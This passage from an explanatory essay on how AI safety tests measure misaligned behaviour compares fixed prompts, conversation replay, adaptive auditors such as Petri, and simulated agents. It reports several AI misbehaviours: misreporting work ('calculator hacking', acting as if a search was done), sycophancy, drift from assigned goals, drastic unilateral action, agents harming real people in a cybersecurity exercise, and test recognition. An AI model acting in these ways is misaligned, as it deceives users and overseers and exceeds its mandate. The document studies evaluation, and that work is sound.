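Two kinds of comparison remain valid despite these objections. One is to run each system from the start in the same environment and add up what happens until the end. Comparing Doer's 1 misuse in 1,000 episodes with Asker's 0 is an example. In medicine, according to the same article on time-to-event data that reports the objection to principal strata, there is no debate that differences in overall probabilities after random assignment are causal.

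Comparing the two assistants requires a common scale, because they differ in more than misuse. Asker asks 100 questions in 1,000 episodes. If each takes a user two minutes to answer, users spend 200 minutes answering Asker, while Doer commits one misuse. Which assistant is better depends on whether one misuse does more harm than the loss of those 200 minutes, and different offices might judge that differently.

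The lemma also requires the environment to be the same for both policies. Step 3 of the proof assumed that the first input has the same distribution for both policies, and step 4 assumed that the environment reacts to an output in the same way whichever policy produced it. Both assumptions can fail in performative reinforcement learning, the setting that Mandal and colleagues study. If users sent Doer twice as many ambiguous requests, the designers could still compare its rate of 1 in 500 with Asker's 0, but applying the lemma to figures from Asker's office would give the wrong answer.

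Running both assistants side by side may not settle the comparison either. Suppose the office assigns each job to Asker or Doer at random, and the users can't tell which one they have. They will adjust to the mix, so neither assistant faces users who behave as they would if it ran alone. Mandal's analysis of randomly chosen policies assumes this doesn't happen, and he notes that an environment that responded to the mixture as a whole would need a different definition.

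Even in a single environment with an agreed scale, the total leaves out what the two systems would do on inputs that neither met. Asker's total is 0 in this office, but it would not be 0 in the careless office, where users paste passwords into their requests.

Two systems can also be compared when one is at least as good on every input, provided that "good" takes account of what the response leads to. The lemma shows why. If, in every situation, letting B respond once and then handing over to A does no worse than leaving A in charge, no term in the sum is positive, so B's total can't be higher than A's, however often each situation comes up. Kakade and Langford impose the same condition on a training method that replaces the whole policy at once. Improvement is guaranteed only if the new policy chooses a better action in every situation.

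Doer behaves at least as well as Asker on each input, but it doesn't meet this condition against Asker, because proceeding on an ambiguous request raises the expected misuse when Asker handles the rest. Asker's twin meets the condition against both Doer and Asker, because its questions never raise the expected misuse, and neither does ignoring a password.

This comparison can leave two systems unranked, as it does Asker and Doer, and it doesn't show how much better the better one is. The twin may be far safer than Asker or, in an office where no assistant ever sees a password, exactly as safe. The comparison also counts only the drawbacks the designers include. If they add the two minutes that each question takes, the twin no longer does better than Doer on every input, since asking takes 2 minutes and prevents only 0.01 misuses. To rank two systems in one office, the designers need to check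 the condition only on the inputs the better system meets there. If they want the ranking to hold in another office, they also need to check the condition on the inputs the better system would meet in that office.

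## What do tests of present AI models measure?

The most reliable way to compare Asker and Doer was to run each from the start in the same office. Few tests of present AI models do this. Usually some of the inputs come from elsewhere, such as a question set, an older model, or another AI system posing as a user. The score then partly reflects inputs that the tested model's own behaviour might never have produced. The table groups tests by where the inputs come from and shows the result each would give for the two assistants.

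| Test | Whose inputs it samples | Asker's misuse | Doer's misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts (routine and ambiguous requests) | The test authors' | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed history that ends with the password in view | The test authors' | 100% | 2% |
| Replay of Doer's records from the office | Doer's | 4.5% | 0.09% |
| Tester that adapts to the assistant | The tester's and the assistant's, jointly | 100% | 64% |
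| Simulated office in which the assistant is left to run | The assistant's own | 0 | 0.1% |

The first three rows give shares of scored responses, the fourth gives the share of audits that find at least one misuse, and the last gives the share of episodes. In the replay, testers take every input in Doer's records and let each assistant write the next response. Doer gets an average of 1.1 inputs per episode and sees the password in 5% of episodes, so 4.5% of the replayed inputs contain it. The adaptive tester can show the assistant a password and, if the assistant leaves it alone, rewind and try again, for up to 50 tries in total. Doer has a 2% chance of misusing the password on each try, so its chance of at least one misuse in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.

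Doer does better in three rows, Asker does better in one and they tie in one, although neither assistant's policy ever changes.

### Fixed prompts and a bound on the error

Many safety datasets consist of fixed prompts, each with two fixed responses and a label for the better one. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points out that such a dataset can't show how often a model would ask for clarification instead of answering, because it never samples the model's responses. In the office, Asker and Doer differ visibly only in how often they ask for clarification.

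Razeghi puts a limit on the resulting error. Let P be the distribution of prompts together with the model's own responses, and Q the distribution of the same prompts with the dataset's responses. A loss between 0 and L measures how misaligned a response is. Then:

|average loss under P − average loss under Q| ≤ 2L × TV(P, Q)

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Since both distributions have the same prompts, TV equals the distance between the model's responses and the dataset's, averaged over prompts.

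Suppose that half of a dataset's responses to ambiguous requests ask a question and half proceed, and that its responses to routine requests match Asker's. Asker always asks when a request is ambiguous, so the distance is 0.5 on ambiguous requests and 0 on routine ones, or 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 on average. With L at 1, the two average losses can differ by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The factor of 2 is necessary only if the loss can be negative. For a loss between 0 and L, the gap is at most L × TV, which is 0.05 here.

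The assumption that the prompts are the same is a bigger limitation. Razeghi states this assumption and notes that earlier outputs in a long conversation affect how a model interprets later inputs, but the formula covers only one prompt and one response. If a dataset's responses always proceed, as the adjusted Asker does, the distance is zero, and the bound guarantees that the dataset gives the right average loss for these prompts. That average is right, because proceeding is harmless in itself. In the office, though, the adjusted Asker would still misuse a password in 1 episode in 20. The dataset misses this because the password arrives only after the Asker proceeds, and no prompt in the dataset includes one.

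A second term can cover the difference in prompts. If the model would meet prompts with distribution ρ and the dataset has distribution ρ′, then for a loss between 0 and L the gap is at most:

L × [TV(ρ, ρ′) + the average distance between the responses on the dataset's prompts]

Suppose testers collect the inputs that the original Asker met and let the adjusted Asker respond to them. The last term is zero because the adjusted Asker produces the responses. The first term is about 0.09 because 0.1 of every 1.1 inputs would be different. The testers would find no misuse, but in use 4.5% of the adjusted Asker's responses would be misuses, which is within the limit. However, calculating TV(ρ, ρ′) requires knowing which inputs the adjusted Asker would meet, and finding that out requires running it.

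### Conversations that somebody else has begun

Tests of multi-turn conversation need a source for the earlier turns. *MultiVerse* (2025), a benchmark for models that take in both images and text, gives every model the same reference history by default to make the comparison fair. Because the style of that history may suit some models better than others, it also tests 18 models on histories they generate themselves.

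Both kinds of test are fair, but in different ways. A shared history gives every model the same inputs, as when testers put the password in front of both assistants. With self-generated histories, the result also depends on how each model responds to its own earlier answers.

In *TurnWise* (2026), when a weaker model wrote the earlier replies in the shared history, the models' absolute scores changed but their overall ranking typically didn't. This is reassuring for comparisons of conversational skill. However, separating Asker from Doer would take a larger change, letting each model's replies influence what the user says next.

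Models can perform differently when a user gives them the same information over several turns instead of all at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compares models on the same tasks in a single message and in a conversation where a simulated user reveals the task piece by piece. According to *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), models did substantially worse in the multi-turn version, attempted answers too early, made unsupported assumptions and relied on their own previous responses.

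Training can remove much of this loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models trained for the purpose reached 92–100% of their single-message performance on multi-turn maths tasks, closing 75–100% of the gap. So the earlier result, which shows how particular models handled long conversations in 2025, doesn't establish a permanent limit. These tests also measure competence, and a wrong answer to a maths problem isn't misaligned behaviour.

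*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* uses a narrower design to measure how much of a model's later behaviour comes from its own accumulated replies. It takes completed conversations and keeps the user's messages as they were. A model can affect its inputs through its own text and through the user's reaction to that text, and this design lets only the first vary.

Testing driving software against a recorded trip leaves out the effect of the software's steering on what its cameras would show next. The recording shows the road from wherever the recorded driver steered, even if the software would have left the road two seconds earlier. A simulator that responds to the software's steering would show a ditch at that point. This is the problem behind Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound of 2010.

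### Replaying an earlier model's conversations

Developers have a large supply of real conversations with earlier models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use them to forecast how a new OpenAI model will behave:

1. They sample conversations from a model already in use and keep each one up to a particular user message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
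3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counts replies that belong to known kinds.
4. After release, they count misbehaviour in the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It compares replay mainly with a fixed set of prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the fixed prompts in 7. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the fixed prompts in 16.

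The fixed prompts sometimes wrongly predicted whether a new model would be safer in real use. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe responses to 4.1% of the hard prompts about violent wrongdoing, compared with 1.8% for GPT-5. In real use, the rate fell from 35.2 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 19.7 for GPT-5.1, and replay had predicted a fall. The ranking reversed because the hard prompts were an unusual selection, so the reversal isn't evidence that either model's behaviour affected its inputs.

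Forecasting the actual rates was harder. Williams and colleagues fixed their final predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release and corrected errors in the comparison figures after seeing the results. Replay was closer than the fixed prompts in 6 of 9 categories. It was closer than a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 in 11 of 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 where the rate changed substantially, but by their main measure its average accuracy was no better than that forecast's. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2.

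To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations begun with GPT-5.4 itself. This allowed two comparisons:

- GPT-5.4's replies to its own replayed conversations, compared with its replies in real use. Any difference comes from the artificial set-up, such as tools that don't work as they do in ChatGPT.
- GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with its replies to its own. Any difference comes from using another model's inputs.

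The largest errors came from the artificial set-up. With a perfect set-up, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is the most direct measurement here of how much it matters when a test uses another model's inputs. For these models, it mattered less than one might fear.

The same can't be assumed for every pair of systems, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive versions from one company, used by much the same public for much the same things. Some of the 2.5 may also reflect changes in what people were asking about, since the conversations came from different months. Each replay covers only one reply, so it misses any effect of that reply on the user's next message. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but they warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden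 change in a model's capabilities. Asker and Doer differ in a habit whose effect on later messages a single-reply replay can't show.

Replays have an advantage over tests written by hand, because a model is less likely to recognise them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to judge whether conversations were tests, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of conventional evaluations.

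### Replaying the conversations that went badly

A laboratory can also choose which conversations to replay. Anthropic tests how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm by giving it parts of real conversations in which an older Claude model sometimes responded less appropriately. The new model reads the older model's replies as its own. Anthropic says Claude tries to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction. Anthropic used the same method to test Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on conversations about personal guidance in which earlier models had been sycophantic.

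The new models might never have let those conversations get so far, so the tests measure how well a model recovers from mistakes already in the conversation, not how often it makes its own. OpenAI gives a similar warning about the tests of emotional reliance and mental health that it added to the GPT-5 system card. It built them around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses, and says the error rates don't represent average use.

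Testing a new model on the old one's past failures also makes the new model look better than it is, unless the testers run the old one again. Suppose the office keeps the 20 records, out of 20,000 episodes, in which Doer misused a password. Doer's failure rate in those records is 100% because the office kept only failures. If Doer saw the same 20 inputs again, it would misuse the password 2% of the time. An identical copy with a new name would therefore seem to have cut failures by 98%.

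People outside the companies rarely have recent conversations to replay, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better. Old conversations with much weaker models were still useful for predicting how new models behave, at least for ordinary chat.

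### Testers that adapt

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a tool for automated audits. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a plain description of a scenario. An AI auditor then plays the user, invents tools and their results, and tries to bring out the behaviour being tested. It can roll the conversation back and try something else, or write part of the tested model's replies. An AI judge scores the conversation.

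In Anthropic's pilot, five models each served as both auditor and judge. Every auditor ran 111 seeds on each of the 14 tested models, which gave 555 conversations per model. All five judges scored each conversation, for 2,775 scores per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results on most measures.

Two models that start from the same seed may face different conversations, since the auditor follows promising leads and drops unproductive ones. A model's habits affected the audit in some of Anthropic's tests of whether models would report wrongdoing on their own. The auditor sometimes set up scenes in which the model raised its concern with the user and waited for instructions. The auditor then asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know, so the test measured whether the model followed instructions. An Asker would cause this more often than a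 Doer.

The auditor's messages aren't typical of human users. Anthropic found that they contained 5.8 times as many questions as people's messages and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Auditors also differ from one another, as do judges. For example, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did.

Anthropic says that Petri's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, though their relative values are generally informative. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the absolute figures depend on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could plausibly bring out each behaviour. The new version used 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges.

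The mixture of seeds can also change how models rank, if they fail on different seeds. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of conversations from seeds about money and 20% from seeds about secrets, while model B misbehaves in 30% and 5%. With equal numbers of each kind of seed, A looks better, averaging 15% to B's 17.5%. If three quarters of the seeds are about secrets, B looks better, averaging about 11% to A's 17.5%. A relative score avoids this problem only if one model does better on every kind of seed, or if the test uses each kind of seed as often as that situation comes up in use.

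The changes in Petri 2.0 also made it easier to confuse missing an input with behaving well on it. To make the tests harder to recognise, Anthropic placed opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material. Several models then received lower scores for taking drastic action on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the conversations and found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunities, which probably explains the lower scores. The tests therefore didn't show what those models would have done with the opportunities, but someone looking only at the scores might have concluded that the models had become better behaved.

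Petri is valuable for finding problems quickly, and Anthropic says it isn't primarily a benchmark. The tool is now based outside the company, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes it as a collaboration with a team at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. In the office example, an adaptive auditor would be the quickest way to discover that Asker misuses passwords, but it would not show how rarely Asker finds one.

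### Agents left to run

Among tests of present models, those that place an agent in a simulated workplace come closest to letting it produce its own inputs. *Technical Report* (2025) tested agents in a simulated stock market for *goal drift*, the tendency to move away from an assigned objective, and all of them drifted under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues ran a modified version of the test on newer models.

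In one simulation, an agent invests for a fictional hedge fund and is instructed to maximise profit. It also receives market news and stakeholder messages that favour reducing emissions instead, and no investment serves both goals. If the agent has invested its whole budget, its drift score is the share in low-emission stocks, so $70 in profitable stocks and $30 in low-emission ones gives a score of 0.3.

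All the newer models showed zero or almost zero drift over 30 steps, although Menon and colleagues also gave them clearer instructions than the original study had. The researchers then ran GPT-4o-mini, an older model that drifted, for 30 steps and had each model take over for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept going in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Each experiment had ten runs per model, and most models' results varied a good deal between runs.

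A model can score perfectly on the inputs its own behaviour leads to and badly on a history it would not have produced. If it never has to continue another model's unfinished work, the first score is the one that matters for practical alignment. But companies do replace models, and when a company does this in the middle of a long project, the new model's inputs include the old model's history.

A model's own history can also mislead it. Menon and colleagues ran an agent with the profit goal for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its instructions to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the version of Claude that reasons at length before acting switched reliably.

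A short test predicted these results poorly. In this test, a user message contradicted the assigned goal, with no other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the assigned goal in every run, and Qwen3-235B did next best, although it was among the models that drifted after a takeover. Gemini 2.5 Flash did very badly on the short test, but its version that reasons at length resisted an inherited history better than Qwen3-235B did.

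Drift isn't necessarily misaligned behaviour in Carlsmith's sense. Some models put new money into the right stocks after a takeover but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget, but it may be incompetence rather than a problem with the models' objectives. GPT-5-mini also drifted when the instructions were vaguer, so ambiguity explains some of the results. The effect of an inherited history also changed considerably when the researchers moved the experiment to an emergency-room setting.

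The main difficulty with these tests is making the simulated environment realistic. An unreleased agent that acts on live systems could cause the harm its testers want to forecast, so the testers have to simulate the files, programs and websites it uses. Williams and colleagues had a language model play the part of the tools in a replay of about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's employees. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to tell real continuations from simulated ones, mistook the simulated one for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

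Williams and colleagues point out that the original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. The simulation is therefore probably least reliable for inputs that only the new model would meet. Even with realistic tools, one run isn't enough, because runs of much the same task can diverge widely. In a cybersecurity exercise described in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents stayed within the task in most runs, but in a few they acted against real people and organisations.

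### What a test report would need to state

A single score can't show that a system is aligned on the inputs it will encounter. A reader would also need to know:

- What the testers ran, including the model's version, instructions, tools and memory. Telling Asker to stop asking questions changes its inputs even if nothing else about it changes. One add-on to Petri, according to Anthropic, runs tests with a model's real instructions and the real software around it.
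- Which inputs followed from the system's own outputs, and who produced the others. For a replay, this means naming the earlier model, the dates and any exclusions. Williams and colleagues' main study, for example, left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files.
- How the environment reacts, including whether simulated users lose patience, delegate more or complain, and how the testers checked this against real use.
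- How often each risky input arrived, separately from how the system responded to it. "No misuse" means little for Asker without "no passwords seen".
- What counted as misaligned. A count that includes wrong answers and misunderstood instructions measures something broader than Carlsmith's definition.
- How many runs there were and how long each lasted, compared with the planned deployment.

The number of test episodes limits what a clean result can show. If a system never misbehaves in N independent episodes, we can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/N. After 1,000 clean episodes, the rate could still be 0.3%, or about 30 cases of misbehaviour in a deployment of 10,000 episodes. To show with the same confidence that the chance of even one case in a deployment is below 5%, the test would have to be about 60 times as long as the deployment, so 10,000 episodes of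 office work would require about 600,000 simulated ones.

Rare failures are even harder to find by replay. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest sampling more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely and correcting for this in the estimate. But the overlap condition still applies, because this works only if the old conversations contain the dangerous inputs.

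Testers could therefore report an estimated rate, its margin of error and the length of deployment it covers, then repeat the measurement once the system is in use. Williams and colleagues do this with the rates of misbehaviour. To check the inputs too, the office would have to record how often passwords turned up and compare that with the simulation's 1 episode in 20.
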